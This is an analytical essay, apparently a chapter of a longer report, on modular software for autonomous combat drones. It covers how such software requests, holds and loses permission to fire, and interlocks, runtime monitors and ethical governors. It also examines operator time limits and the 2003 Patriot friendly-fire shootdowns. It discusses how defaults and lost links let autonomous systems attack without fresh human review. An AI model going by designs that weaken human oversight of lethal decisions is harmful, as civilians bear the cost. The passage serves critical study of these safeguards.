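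The first tests on the CCA prototypes came in February 2026, when General Atomics' YFQ-42A flew with Sidekick, mission software from Collins Aerospace. The aircraft carried out commands from a person on the ground for more than four hours, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA)* page.

Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Anduril CCA Switches AI Pilots Midflight* reports that Anduril's YFQ-44A used two companies' software in one flight on 24 February. The aircraft took off and flew to a designated point, where Shield AI's Hivemind software took over and completed a series of test tasks. Anduril then switched the aircraft to its own software, Lattice, which completed the same tasks before the aircraft landed.

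The switch is good evidence that the interface works, because the aircraft stayed under control while the program directing it changed, and two companies' software flew the same tasks. It is much weaker evidence about combat. Lt. Col. Matthew Jensen, who commands the unit developing tactics for these aircraft, compared the software at this stage to a student pilot who has to show the ability to fly, stay in an assigned space and avoid other aircraft. Anduril switched the software between two sets of tasks. Switching during an attack would be harder, because the outgoing software might be tracking a possible target and have permission to attack it. The incoming software would have to receive both the tracking data and the permission correctly, or start again.

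In June 2026 the Air Force ordered both aircraft into production and put six companies in a pool of mission-software suppliers, including Anduril, whose Lattice software it had not been considering in February. All six must keep their software compliant with A-GRA, according to the Air Force's *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts*. Three are competing to become the main supplier, which the Air Force plans to choose by summer 2027. Suppliers receive their full licence fee only if the software gives operators a useful combat capability, so they have a strong incentive to keep changing it.

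### How much faster a swap becomes

In August 2025, Col. John Dayton, a senior official for mission-system architecture, said that replacing an operator interface (the screens and controls through which a person directs the aircraft) used to take four months and now took less than five hours. He added that the architecture was "proving itself out in the lab" (Taylor, 2025, *Collaborative Combat Aircraft autonomy architecture, air vehicle being developed separately, official says*).

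Five hours is plausible for connecting a new interface in a laboratory. It is unclear whether that includes any testing, and it can't include much training for the operators who will use the new screens. Replacing the mission software is a bigger job. A Shield AI employee told Air & Space Forces Magazine that integrating Hivemind with a new aircraft takes weeks, whereas the Air Force promises "hours rather than months" on its A-GRA page.

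The Air Force's claims about airworthiness also vary in strength. Its 2025 briefing said A-GRA "minimizes" the effect of new software on airworthiness, and *Mission Systems ASE Architecture Review Board* (Liu and Noble, 2026) described the effects as "reduced". In July 2026 the Air Force Life Cycle Management Center's *Air Force accelerates warfighter tech, releases foundational open architectures* went further, promising rapid updates "without impacting airworthiness".

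The weaker wording is more believable. Jensen lists avoiding other aircraft among the basics for the mission software, so an update that made the mission software worse at this would endanger those aircraft even if the flight software were unchanged. The flight software could prevent a collision only if it could detect other aircraft on its own and had the authority to override the mission software.

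### Weapons behind their own interfaces

A-GRA covers the boundary between flight and mission software, but the Air Force has separate standards for weapons. One of these, the Universal Armament Interface, defines how an aircraft communicates with the weapons it carries. Liu and Noble estimate that it cuts the time needed to integrate a weapon with an aircraft from 7.5 years to 1.5 and saves about $22 million. Of the six years saved, four and a half come from software development, one from writing interface documents and only half a year from laboratory work.

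The Weapon Open System Architecture divides the inside of a munition into parts such as the seeker, navigation, guidance and fuze, so that developers can replace one without redesigning the others. It requires a third party to check compliance. Its developers also want to demonstrate updating some of these parts in flight, so a missile could hit its target with different software than it had at launch.

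These standards help a weapon leave the aircraft safely and function afterwards, but they don't help it choose the right target. *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition* (Stassis, 2026) reports that the YFQ-42A fired an AIM-120 air-to-air missile at a digital target over the Mojave Desert. Such a test can show that the missile clears the bay and receives its instructions, but not whether any software would have distinguished a hostile aircraft from an airliner, because there was no real aircraft to identify.

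### PYRAMID's smaller components

Britain has chosen a much finer division. The PYRAMID programme began in 2014 and published its current technical standard in 2025. Its reference architecture breaks an air system's software into many components, each responsible for one subject, such as permission to act. The standard defines each component's responsibilities, and each programme decides how the component meets them and how well.

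Each component covers a different subject, so components describe the same object in different terms. In the Ministry's example, one component describes a missile on a wing as a mass that can detach from the aircraft, and another describes it as something that can destroy a target. A component that calculates the aircraft's balance doesn't need data on what the warhead does, so engineers can change that data without changing the balance calculation.

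Software called a bridge connects the components and translates between their terms. When a missile leaves the wing, a bridge must ensure that the balance component subtracts the missile's mass and that the weapons component removes it from the list of available weapons. If only one component is updated, the two will hold contradictory descriptions of the aircraft, even if each works correctly by itself.

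The division has worked in demonstrations. The UK Ministry of Defence's *PYRAMID* guide reports that in 2022 the company GDUK independently built a component from the published documents, and BAE Systems integrated it into a demonstrator. GDUK later rebuilt its stores management system, which manages an aircraft's weapons, using the same approach. Britain and the US Army have also exchanged components and run them in each other's demonstrators.

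A-GRA's main boundary suits a government that wants to buy a complete software pilot, and it lets each supplier organise most of the inside. PYRAMID's smaller components would make it easier to replace or inspect target identification alone, but they need more bridges, and meaning can be lost at each one. The difference isn't absolute, since Liu and Noble also list a flight in which Northrop Grumman's Talon IQ aircraft swapped individual "skills" from other companies.

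### Whether modules can be swapped safely

The case for swapping rests mainly on airworthiness, which doesn't cover the decision to attack. Suppose the mission software misclassifies a bus as a troop carrier and requests a course towards it. The turn is gentle, the altitude is safe and the fuel is sufficient, so the request passes the flight software's checks. If the weapon software checks only that the missile is ready and the aircraft is within launch limits, it won't block the attack either. The isolation protects people from a crashing aircraft, but not from a mistaken attack.

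A-GRA also puts tactical functions on the mission side, which the Air Force intends to update quickly. The software with the most influence over who gets attacked is therefore among the easiest to change. This is reasonable if mistakes need fast corrections, but a light review that is adequate for airworthiness may be far too light for changes to target recognition.

Two modules can also conform to the same interface but define its terms differently. Suppose a recognition module sends messages containing the class "hostile vehicle", a position and a score. The original module uses that class for T-72 tanks only when it has evidence that they belong to the enemy, such as their place in an enemy column. Its replacement uses the class for every T-72. In an area with 12 enemy and eight friendly T-72s, the original reports 12 hostile vehicles and the replacement reports 20. Each is accurate by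 its own supplier's definition. But mission software designed around the original will treat the eight friendly tanks as targets, and an automatic check of the message format will not detect the error.

Scores can shift in the same way. If the replacement is more overconfident than the original, a rule such as "consider only targets above 0.9" lets through more false reports, even though the rule is unchanged.

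Meanings are hard to keep aligned even with existing standards. The B-21 bomber, the F-35 and the CCA are among the adopters of the Universal Command and Control Interface, a set of messages for military systems. Liu and Noble report that it lacks a common implementation and that programmes have developed their own extensions, so their systems need translators to work together. To fix this, the Air Force plans a core set of messages that every programme would share. PYRAMID requires translation by design. The architecture has no shared data model, as Tesseract Academy notes, so engineers have to build the bridges for each system. If the recognition component reports "tank" and the component that plans attacks expects "hostile vehicle", the engineer who writes the bridge may be deciding which tanks are hostile. Neither component's supplier would have written that rule, which would complicate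 any dispute over responsibility for a mistake.

Even with agreed meanings, two modules that each work correctly can work poorly together. Suppose a drone's mission software abandons an attack after the recognition module fails to find the target in five consecutive updates. At ten updates a second, this takes half a second, during which a drone flying at 100 km/h covers 14 metres. A more accurate but slower module that updates twice a second increases the delay to 2.5 seconds and the distance to 69 metres. The new module may do better than the original on every recognition test, so only a test of the two programs together would reveal the longer delay.

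Testing every combination thoroughly soon becomes impractical. Two types of aircraft and six suppliers of mission software make 12 pairings. If each supplier released one update a month, the Air Force would have 144 new pairings to consider each year, before counting different weapons or recognition modules. It would have to reuse some earlier evidence, and it is hard to know which evidence still applies after a change. Programmes that comply with a reference architecture still have to work this out. PYRAMID's guidance includes only an indicative safety analysis and makes each programme responsible for showing that its own system is safe.

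Defenders of modular design can reply that a single block of software has all these problems and makes them harder to find. Its recognition and planning code can also define "hostile" differently, but an outside tester may have no way to see the messages between them. A clear interface lets engineers record those messages. They can also feed the same sensor recordings to an old and a new recognition module, compare the two sets of reports and investigate every difference. In the T-72 example, the comparison would show eight extra hostile vehicles, provided that the recordings included friendly tanks. The Air Force is already building test tools for A-GRA alongside the standard.

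Interfaces also make it easier to remove a bad module. If a recognition model starts mistaking farm vehicles for tanks, a military that depends on one supplier for the whole system may have to wait for that firm to fix it or keep flying with the fault. With a modular system, it can go back to the previous model or use a competitor's. Engineers can also put an independent check between the recognition module and the weapon, such as one that blocks any target outside an approved area, and leave it unchanged when they replace the module.

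The reply is a convincing argument for modular design, but it doesn't show that a compliant module is safe to install. To ensure that, the interface would have to specify more than message format. A definition of "hostile vehicle" should include what evidence the label requires, how often a label with a given score is correct, and in which terrain and weather the supplier measured this. Installing a replacement that can't meet the definition changes the weapon's target profile, even if the module can be connected in under five hours.

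## How software asks for, holds and loses permission to fire

A drone whose software has recognised a tank still needs authorisation to attack it, either from a person or from a rule that a person approved. The guidance for PYRAMID, Britain's architecture of small software components, is one of the most detailed public accounts of how software obtains this authorisation. BAE Systems produced the documents for the government, according to the UK Ministry of Defence's *PYRAMID Exploiters Pack v6 Notification of Changes* (2024). The government restructured them in March 2025 so that PYRAMID can become a UK Defence Standard, according to the ministry's *PYRAMID Technical Standard and Guidance* page. PYRAMID is a template, and each programme sets its own rules, so the guidance doesn't show how any particular British weapon works.

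### What a component may do without a request

The UK Ministry of Defence starts from the principle that every activity needs some form of operator authorisation. A general rule built into the design counts as authorisation, so an action can be "authorised" even if no operator considered it that day. The roboticist Ronald Arkin made a similar argument about autonomous weapons in a paper for the United Nations. He wrote that a person is still in the loop "at the highest level", because the robot acts only in support of a mission that someone gave it. That is true, but it doesn't show that anyone considered the particular attack.

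Each PYRAMID component has an autonomy remit, the set of actions it may take without requesting authorisation. Some actions are part of its normal behaviour. For others, it must get authorisation or check that the authorisation it has is still valid. It may also be allowed some actions until another component prohibits them.

These defaults matter when a message is lost. A drone that needs permission to release a weapon will not release it if the permission never arrives, whereas a drone that may release weapons until it receives a prohibition remains free to fire if the prohibition is lost. The guidance lets each programme choose its default, but only the first is cautious for weapon release.

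What the software is allowed to do can also change in flight. The guidance mentions allowing more autonomy when the operator is busy or when communication fails. This is sensible for navigation, since an aircraft that has lost contact has to fly home on its own. Applied to weapons, it would give the software more authority just when people lose the ability to check it.

### How rules constrain an action

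A component called Operational Rules and Limits determines which rules apply at a given moment. It starts from a library of rules that may cover many kinds of mission. Some are active in a particular region, and an active rule applies only in the conditions it specifies. The component turns each applicable rule into a constraint, a specific limit on what other components may do.

The UK Ministry of Defence gives the example of an aircraft with a jamming transmitter on each wingtip. The rules of engagement permit electronic warfare, but an emissions policy forbids jamming in region 1, and a tactic forbids transmitting towards a possible threat within 50 kilometres. Neither transmitter may operate in region 1. When the aircraft crosses into region 2, the left transmitter becomes available, but the right one faces the threat and stays off. Permission from one source therefore doesn't cancel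 a prohibition from another. Similarly, permission to attack tanks would not lift a ban on attacks within 500 metres of a hospital.

Keeping the rules in one component means that fewer parts of the system handle secret rules and that all parts follow the same version, but a mistake in a rule affects every component that rule constrains.

Authorisation lifts a constraint in a particular case. In the guidance's main example, an aircraft may not enter restricted airspace without authorisation. Bad weather blocks its route, and the routing software finds another that crosses the restricted zone. The component that handles airspace rules sends a request to the Authorisation component, which looks up who may approve the crossing and obtains that person's decision. The person approves, the constraint temporarily stops applying, and the aircraft takes the new route.

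The comparison with weapons is limited. An aircraft blown by wind into forbidden airspace can fly out again, and under the guidance, components should report and correct such breaches. Nobody can correct a breach of a rule against firing, so the software has to check that rule before it releases the weapon.

### From approving an attack to releasing the weapon

PYRAMID components request authorisation in two stages. For example, when Target Engagement, the component that plans attacks, has a plan that needs approval, it first checks with the Authorisation component whether anyone could approve it, to avoid relying on a plan that nobody can authorise. It requests permission only when it is time to carry out the plan. The authoriser can ask for supporting information before deciding.

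In the guidance's diagram, this information comes only from the component that made the request, although according to a note the authoriser may need other sources. For an attack, other sources seem essential, because otherwise the attack software alone chooses what information the authoriser receives. Another drone's camera or a map of protected buildings is more likely than the attack software to reveal a reason to refuse.

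The guidance also suggests that planning software can mark a plan as less robust if the plan might need further permission. A planner that ranked attacks this way would tend to favour those that need the least human approval. Designers can avoid this by leaving the need for approval out of the ranking.

Permission to attack does not always include permission to release the weapon. The guidance describes an air-to-ground attack in which an operator starts a plan that someone has already approved. The software then powers up the weapon, flies the route, searches for the target and keeps recalculating the release point in case the target moves. Meanwhile, the information behind the original approval gets older. The UK Ministry of Defence says a system may need separate authorisation before it commits to releasing a weapon, and this ageing information is a good reason for it.

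Release software can be designed to treat approval of the attack as approval of the release, to check that the approval is on file and still valid, or to obtain a new decision from a person. The check protects against outdated or corrupted commands but involves no new human judgement. If the target drives into a school playground after the first approval and no coded condition covers schools, only a new decision gives someone a chance to notice.

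The guidance's attack scenarios begin after someone has selected the target and don't cover how to establish that the rules of engagement permit attacking it. PYRAMID therefore specifies how permission passes through the software in much more detail than how to decide whether to give it.

### What an operator's silence means

The guidance describes six styles of interaction, using the choice of a flight route as its example. It doesn't discuss silence directly, but its descriptions imply what happens if the operator does not respond:

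| Style | What the system does | If the operator is silent |
|---|---|---|
| None | Plays no part in finding or choosing a solution | The system does nothing |
| Advice only if requested | Produces options that meet the operator's criteria | No options appear |
| Advice | Produces options and carries out the one the operator selects | Nothing happens |
| Advice and action if authorised | Recommends an option and acts once the operator approves | Nothing happens: silence is a refusal |
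| Action unless revoked | Presents its best option and acts unless the operator objects | The system acts: silence is consent |
| Full autonomy | Finds the best option and acts, reporting back as required | The system acts: it needs no answer |

If the software has picked the target, "action if authorised" makes a weapon semi-autonomous, because the operator has to select the target by approving it. "Action unless revoked" makes the weapon operator-supervised.

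Silence is especially hard to interpret under "action unless revoked". The operator may agree, may still be reading, or may never have received the proposal. Designers can rule out the last case by having the control station confirm that the proposal reached the screen, and by treating a missing confirmation as a refusal. The confirmation doesn't show that the operator had time to object.

A programme might use the guidance's provision for extra autonomy to have a drone switch from "action if authorised" to "action unless revoked" when communication fails. The operator's silence would then count as consent instead of refusal, at the moment the operator can no longer reply.

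Advance permission is easier to justify when a mistake does little harm. In one of the guidance's scenarios, a commander approves defensive tactics before the flight, such as hard turns, jamming and flares. The aircraft uses them as soon as the software finds that a missile system has locked on and the risk exceeds a set threshold. A false alarm usually wastes some flares, but it can kill people if it triggers an attack.

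### How permission expires or is revoked

A person can attach conditions to a permission, such as a time window or a minimum quality of target data. The Authorisation component stores these conditions with the permission and compares them with the current situation. Unlike an order to stop, an expiry time takes effect even if jamming prevents any message from reaching the vehicle.

If someone revokes permission for an activity already under way, a PYRAMID component stops its own part and any work it has requested from other components. It also removes the constraints it imposed for that plan and reports its progress. Some activities can't simply stop. An aircraft has to keep flying, for example, so the routing component needs a backup plan.

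In *Federated Single-Agent Robotics* (2026), a design for coordinating several robots, revocation by contrast takes effect at the next request and doesn't interrupt an action that has already begun. This is reasonable for a robot putting down a heavy load. For a weapon, the effect depends on what counts as one action. If "fly to the tank and attack it" is a single action, revoking permission during the flight doesn't stop the attack. If the final approach needs a separate request, revoking permission before that request can still stop it.

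In the same design, authority does not pass automatically along a chain of drones. If a scout may send requests to drone B, and B may send requests to drone C, the scout still has no authority over C.

Revoking permission for a plan doesn't cancel the task it was meant to complete. After a revocation, PYRAMID components work out what remains of the task and look for another way to complete it. An operator who revokes permission to attack a tank because a bus is nearby might soon receive a proposal to attack the tank from another direction. To rule out any attack, the operator has to withdraw the task as well.

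Launch also puts a physical limit on revoking permission. In the UK Ministry of Defence's release sequence for a missile on a rail, the software unlocks and arms the missile and then fires its motor. After that, revocation works only if the missile itself can receive commands.

### A permission that outlasts its reasons

A permission can remain valid after the reasons for it have gone. Suppose that at 10:00 an operator watches live video of a tank beside a country road and sees no civilians nearby. The operator gives a drone permission to attack the tank within the next 20 minutes, inside a marked area, if the recognition score is above 0.9. At 10:06 jamming cuts the link, and the designers have chosen to let attacks continue after a lost link. At 10:12 a bus stops 15 metres from the tank. At 10:14 the drone is ready to attack, and the software checks the permission:

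| Condition | Situation at 10:14 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The time is before 10:20 | Six minutes remain | Pass |
| The target is inside the area | The tank has not moved | Pass |
| The score is above 0.9 | The score for "tank" is 0.94 | Pass |
| Nobody has revoked the permission | The drone has received no revocation | Pass |

The drone attacks even though every component has worked as designed. The label is correct, because the score applies only to the tank and not to what is next to it. The check for revocation provides very little protection here because, with the link down, it would give the same result even if the operator had learned about the bus and spent two minutes pressing the stop button.

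The attack could still be lawful with the bus there, but the law requires someone to weigh the expected harm to civilians against the military advantage of destroying the tank. The operator did this at 10:00 for a scene without a bus, and nobody has done it since.

Several added conditions or defaults could have stopped the attack, each at a military cost:

| Condition or default | Effect in this case | Military cost |
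|---|---|---|
| Permission lasts 10 minutes | It expires at 10:10 | The drone can't carry out attacks that take longer |
| Permission lapses two minutes after the last contact with the operator | It lapses at 10:08 | Two minutes of jamming protects the target |
| Release needs fresh human permission | The permission can't arrive | Jamming just before release protects the target |
| The software detects no civilian vehicle within 50 metres | The attack stops if the software recognises the bus | The enemy can park beside civilian vehicles, and false detections block lawful attacks |
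| Nothing new has appeared within 50 metres since approval | The attack stops if the software detects the bus, whatever label it assigns | Passing traffic and animals block lawful attacks |

The shorter time limit works here only because of the timing. If the bus had stopped at 10:07 and the drone had been ready at 10:09, the attack would have gone ahead. The contact rule is more dependable because it limits how long the drone can act on a scene that people can no longer check. Here, any limit of up to six minutes would have ended the permission by the time the bus stopped. But the rule doesn't ensure that the operator looks at the scene while the link works.

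The last condition in the table doesn't require the software to recognise the bus as a bus. How many attacks it prevents depends on the details. Suppose vehicles pass the tank at random, once every ten minutes on average. The chance that none passes in the 14 minutes between approval and attack is e^(−14/10), or about 25%. If any new arrival cancelled the permission for good, the drone would have to abandon about three quarters of its attacks.

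The designers could instead suspend the permission only while the new vehicle is within 50 metres. A car at 30 km/h crosses that 100-metre stretch in 12 seconds, so the rule would block attacks only about 2% of the time. But if a bus dropped off passengers and drove away, the suspension would end with the passengers still beside the tank, unless the sensors detected them too.

The contact limit should depend on the target. A commander might accept a long limit for a missile launcher that is about to fire on a city, but has less reason to accept one for a parked truck that will probably still be there in an hour.

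Conditions of this kind could also be recorded in a formal legal document. In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) propose tying AI systems to identified, legally responsible persons through machine-readable legal instruments, which software evaluates when the systems act. They extend this proposal to military mission plans. Such an instrument could make the conditions explicit and show who is answerable for them, but it would have saved the bus only if someone had included a condition about new arrivals.

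### Interlocks and runtime monitors

Designers can also put safeguards between the attack software and the weapon, such as interlocks that keep the release equipment inactive until certain conditions hold. The UK Ministry of Defence's example checks a master safety switch, permission from the crew, the aircraft's speed, position and attitude, the weapon bay doors, and whether the wheels are bearing weight. Together these checks can prevent a missile from launching on the runway or hitting a closed bay door, but none of them identifies the target.

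The hardware master switch is normally live from take-off to landing, so it blocks nothing in flight. The crew's permission, which may come from a "late arm" switch, is a stronger safeguard because a person can withhold it until the last moment. On an uncrewed aircraft, a remote operator gives that permission over a data link, so the designers must decide whether an "armed" setting stays in force if the link fails.

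Under the guidance, engineers give each component a safety level that determines how rigorously they develop its software. Level A, the strictest, is for failures that kill one or more people, and level B is for failures that cause major injuries or the loss of the aircraft. The guidance assumes level B for failures that send weapons to unintended targets and harm third parties, even though such failures can kill. The levels are only indicative and take other protections into account, which may explain the choice of level B, but a programme should still not copy them without its own analysis.

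A runtime monitor is a simpler, separately checked component that watches a complex one and blocks or replaces its output when that output crosses a limit. *Trust Is Not a Score* (2026) describes the usual pattern, in which breaking a safety condition triggers a switch to a fallback. In the Simplex design, for example, a complex program controls the vehicle while a simple, well-tested one stands by. The monitor has to switch programs while the simple one can still recover the vehicle.

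Geographic limits suit this method well because the monitor needs only the drone's position, speed and direction, which sensors can measure without recognition software. False satellite signals can corrupt the position, however. A drone flying at 100 km/h, or 27.8 metres a second, has a turning radius of v²/g, or about 79 metres, when banked at 45 degrees. If it is heading straight towards the edge of its permitted area and the switch takes half a second, it covers another 14 metres before turning, so the monitor must act at least 93 metres before the edge.

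Time limits are simpler still, because the monitor needs only a reliable clock. A limit such as "no civilians near the target" is much harder to apply, since finding civilians in sensor data requires another complex recognition program. If the fallback is to refer the decision to a person, someone has to be available, and *Trust Is Not a Score* notes that runtime enforcement typically does not take human capacity into account.

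BAE Systems' *Why military autonomy should think like a brain, not a black box* (2026) describes a "deterministic layer" that checks every proposed action against the rules of engagement, human authorisation and geographic limits. The layer always produces the same result from the same inputs, which makes it easier to test. But if the recognition software mislabels a bus as a troop carrier, the bus could still pass the layer's checks, just as it could pass the flight software's.

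### Arkin's ethical governor

Arkin's "ethical governor" was an attempt to include the law of war in such a check. It is a separate module that sits between the software that proposes an attack and the equipment that carries it out, and can veto the attack. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018) describes it as generally credited with being the first implementation of ethical machine reasoning.

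Arkin's team at the Georgia Institute of Technology built a prototype governor in a simulator. Recognition software gives the governor a class for each target and a degree of certainty, which has to exceed a threshold for the mission. The governor turns this and other data into statements such as "the target is near a cultural landmark" and compares them with its prohibitions. It blocks the attack if any prohibition applies or if no active rule requires the attack.

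To limit the damage, the governor then searches for the release position with the least predicted destruction, starting with the most effective weapon. If the predicted destruction is still too great for the target's military importance, it repeats the search with a less effective weapon. If no weapon is acceptable, it does not permit firing.

The design has several strengths. Prohibitions take priority, an attack needs a positive reason, and changing the stored laws of war requires two-key permission. *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (2020) points out that systems of this type can also report which constraint blocked an action. An engineer can see why the governor refused, which is much harder with a neural network.

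The governor rebuilds its evidence for every proposed attack, so it might have stopped the drone at 10:14 if its rules had prohibited attacks near civilian vehicles and the recognition software had reported the bus. If the software missed the bus, the prohibition would not apply, just as if the road were empty. A more cautious rule would require positive evidence that the area is clear, but it would block lawful attacks more often because a camera often can't see behind trees or buildings.

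*Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence* (2024) raises the same problem about people, which is how to ensure that the robot classifies them correctly. Soldiers may have laid down their weapons, and civilians may be taking part in the fighting. Arkin's team acknowledged that it assumed accurate target discrimination, which it expected to become possible.

*Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* concludes that no known ethical governor could make the inference needed to judge proportionality. Arkin's prototype calculates predicted destruction, but the target's military importance, which is the hardest part to judge, has to be decided beforehand and entered as an input. If someone enters a higher importance, the governor can permit more destruction.

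Mathematical proof can't close this gap either. *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (2015) applied model checking, which examines every possible state of a mathematical model, to a similar checker. In one scenario, a robot tries to keep a person from falling into a hole. The proof established that the robot chooses an action it predicts will end with the person in the hole only if it predicts the same for every other action. The proof remains valid even if the robot wrongly predicts where the person will walk, in which case the person may still fall.

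An operator may also disagree with the governor. *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems* (Arkin, Wagner and Duncan, 2009) discusses operator overrides alongside a prototype "responsibility advisor". An override that stops an attack is much safer than one that forces an attack the governor has blocked, so forcing an attack should be harder. Arkin told the science writer Paul Hyman that military lawyers would receive a message for review afterwards, which he hoped would discourage illegal engagements. He said he had received "little or no feedback" on whether the Pentagon would use his design. A later version of the governor monitored conversations between patients with Parkinson's disease and their caregivers.

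### When several safeguards share one mistake

If a system's target rule, runtime monitor and ethical governor all rely on the same recognition software, one recognition mistake can defeat all three safeguards. For example, if the software misses a bus 20% of the time, all three will miss it those same times.

If two sensors with separate software each miss 20% of buses, and their errors are independent, both will miss the same bus 4% of the time. But if trees hide 10% of buses from both sensors, and each still misses 20% overall with its remaining errors independent of the other's, both will miss the same bus about 11% of the time.

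The second sensor also causes the system to block more lawful attacks. If each sensor independently reports a civilian vehicle in 5% of scenes that contain none, and either one can block an attack, the system will block nearly 10% of lawful attacks.

Some safeguards don't rely on recognizing objects. A list of the coordinates of hospitals and schools works even if the cameras detect nothing, as long as the list is complete and the drone's position fix is accurate. But the list can't include things that move, such as a bus that stopped beside the target two minutes ago.

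## What the human operator can notice, judge and stop

A person watching live video might notice a bus that the recognition software missed, which is a large part of the case for keeping an operator in the system. But operators also take time to react and make mistakes. Their information usually comes from a screen, which often shows the output of the same software they are supposed to check.

When a person must approve every attack, the value of that check depends on how many mistakes the person catches. In the earlier example, software reported 119 tanks, of which 19 were real and 100 were civilian vehicles. Suppose an operator approves 18 of the real tanks and rejects 90 of the civilian vehicles. Of the 28 approved targets, 10 are then civilian vehicles. An operator who is rushed or trusts the software too much might approve all 19 tanks but reject only 20 of the civilian vehicles, in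 which case 80 of the 99 approved targets are civilian vehicles.

### A time budget for one decision

If a ship's radar detects a missile 12 kilometres away and the missile flies at 600 metres a second, it will arrive in 20 seconds. The crew gets only part of that time. Suppose the defending interceptor has to meet the missile at least 1.8 kilometres from the ship:

| Step | Seconds |
|---|---|
| Missile's flight from detection to the ship | 20 |
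| Tracking and classifying the missile | −4 |
| Displaying it and sounding an alarm | −1 |
| Launching the interceptor | −2 |
| Interceptor's flight to the meeting point | −3 |
| Missile's remaining flight from the meeting point to the ship | −3 |
| Left for the operator | 7 |

If finding the right symbol and pressing a button take three of the seven seconds available, the operator has four left to judge whether the object is a missile. If two missiles arrive together and the operator handles them in turn, each gets three and a half seconds.

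Earlier detection gives the operator more time than faster computing does. Doubling the detection distance from 12 to 24 kilometres adds 20 seconds, all of which can go to the operator, whereas halving the time for tracking and classification adds only two seconds. However, radar can't detect a sea-skimming missile early because the missile stays below the radar's horizon until it is close. If the missile flies twice as fast and is detected at 12 kilometres, the system's own steps take longer than the time available, so the operator has no time to act.

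The operator has the same seven seconds whether they have to approve the shot or can only veto it. If they run out of time, a system that needs approval may not stop the missile before it hits the ship, while one that fires unless vetoed may shoot at an airliner.

In most attacks on ground targets, the target doesn't set a deadline, as an incoming missile does. A parked truck will usually still be there in ten minutes, so any time pressure comes from the commander's plan, the drone's battery or the number of other targets waiting for review. The argument that people are too slow is therefore strong for missile defence but much weaker for many attacks on land.

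### How many vehicles one person can supervise

An operator with several vehicles has to divide their attention between them. Researchers who study teams of robots estimate the maximum number of vehicles, called the fan-out, from how long a vehicle can work without attention and how long each interaction takes:

fan-out = (time alone ÷ interaction time) + 1

The ratio gives the number of other vehicles the operator can attend to while one vehicle works alone, and the 1 adds that vehicle back. The answer depends heavily on the task, as these illustrative figures show:

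| Task | Time alone | Interaction time | Fan-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flying to an area | 300 s | 30 s | 11 |
| Searching a road | 60 s | 30 s | 3 |
| Checking possible targets | 20 s | 40 s | 1.5 |

One person might therefore manage eleven drones on the way to an area but only one once the drones start to find targets.

Even the formula's limit of eleven drones assumes that they need attention one at a time. Each drone in transit needs 30 seconds of attention in every 330, so eleven drones keep the operator busy the whole time. With just five drones that need attention at independent times, there is about a 32% chance that when one needs it, at least one of the other four does too.

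In combat, one event often triggers several requests at once. Suppose a convoy appears and three drones send approval requests at the same time. If the operator takes 30 seconds over each decision, the answers come after 30, 60 and 90 seconds. If the convoy will reach a village in 45 seconds, only the first answer comes in time. Under "action unless revoked", the other two drones may attack without any review. Designers can prevent this by making drones hold their fire until the operator answers, but the drones will then miss some targets.

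Interaction time also includes the seconds an operator needs to recall which road a drone was watching and who was nearby, so an estimate that counts only the time spent pressing buttons will be too optimistic.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The Patriot missile defence system can fire with or without an operator's approval. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot units shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three aircrew.

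On 22 March a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the British inquiry, Patriot's computer classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The criteria were very broad because they covered the many such missiles available worldwide, and the Tornado's descent met them.

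The crew saw a symbol showing an anti-radiation missile heading straight at them. The system queried the object's "identification, friend or foe" (IFF) equipment and got no reply. With about one minute to decide, the crew fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed. The object was an aircraft, and if they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified it as its flight path changed.

A missing IFF reply was already one of the computer's criteria for a missile, so it gave the crew no independent confirmation, although it appeared to. The Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that triggered no cockpit warning, and the battery lacked the codes for a second IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew relied on a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and knew little about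 the wider airspace.

Hawley (2017), an engineering psychologist who led the US Army's work on the vigilance of Patriot operators after the shootdowns, describes what happened next in *Patriot Wars*. Commanders wanted a second look before any further shot, so they had units keep their launchers on standby while the system stayed in automatic mode. Then radar interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready, meaning only that they should prepare to fire. But in automatic mode, a ready launcher fires at once. An interceptor launched at the false track and homed in on a US Navy F/A-18.

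The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, gives a slightly different account, in which the system classified the aircraft itself as a ballistic missile. It cautions that there was often too little data to establish the exact causes.

The Board found that Patriot's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks but not this war, in which coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties and Patriot engaged nine enemy missiles. American units mistakenly engaged friendly aircraft twice, about once per 20,000 sorties, but those mistakes made up 18% of their 11 engagements. This is the problem of rare targets again, in which even a low error rate can make a large share of alarms false. A crew that sees only the alarms has no sense of how many friendly aircraft have passed without one.

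The inquiries also criticised the training. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, reports that earlier tests had revealed the misclassification problem, but this information wasn't included in the operators' training. The Army's board of inquiry criticised "rote drills" and concluded that the system was too lethal for crews trained to such a limited standard. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), Patriot officers had focused on ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills they needed to track aircraft had weakened.

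The Defense Science Board recommended more operator involvement and control. That alone would not have saved the Tornado, because the crew that shot it down did decide to fire. They also needed independent information and training that gave them reasons to doubt the symbol. In the F/A-18 case, the control itself was misleading, because a command that sounded like preparation acted as permission to fire.

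The Army later added similar incidents to its training and taught crews to question the system's classifications. But Hawley reported in 2017 that such mistakes still occurred in tests, especially when events departed from the script. The Air Force also took over the authority to approve Patriot shots, although crews often have too little time to request approval when a ballistic missile is incoming.

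These questions also arise with systems other than Patriot. *Meaning-less Human Control*, a study of air-defence operators, discusses the Patriot cases alongside three airliner shootdowns: Iran Air 655 in 1988, Malaysia Airlines 17 in 2014 and Ukraine International Airlines 752 in 2020.

### Experiments on automation bias

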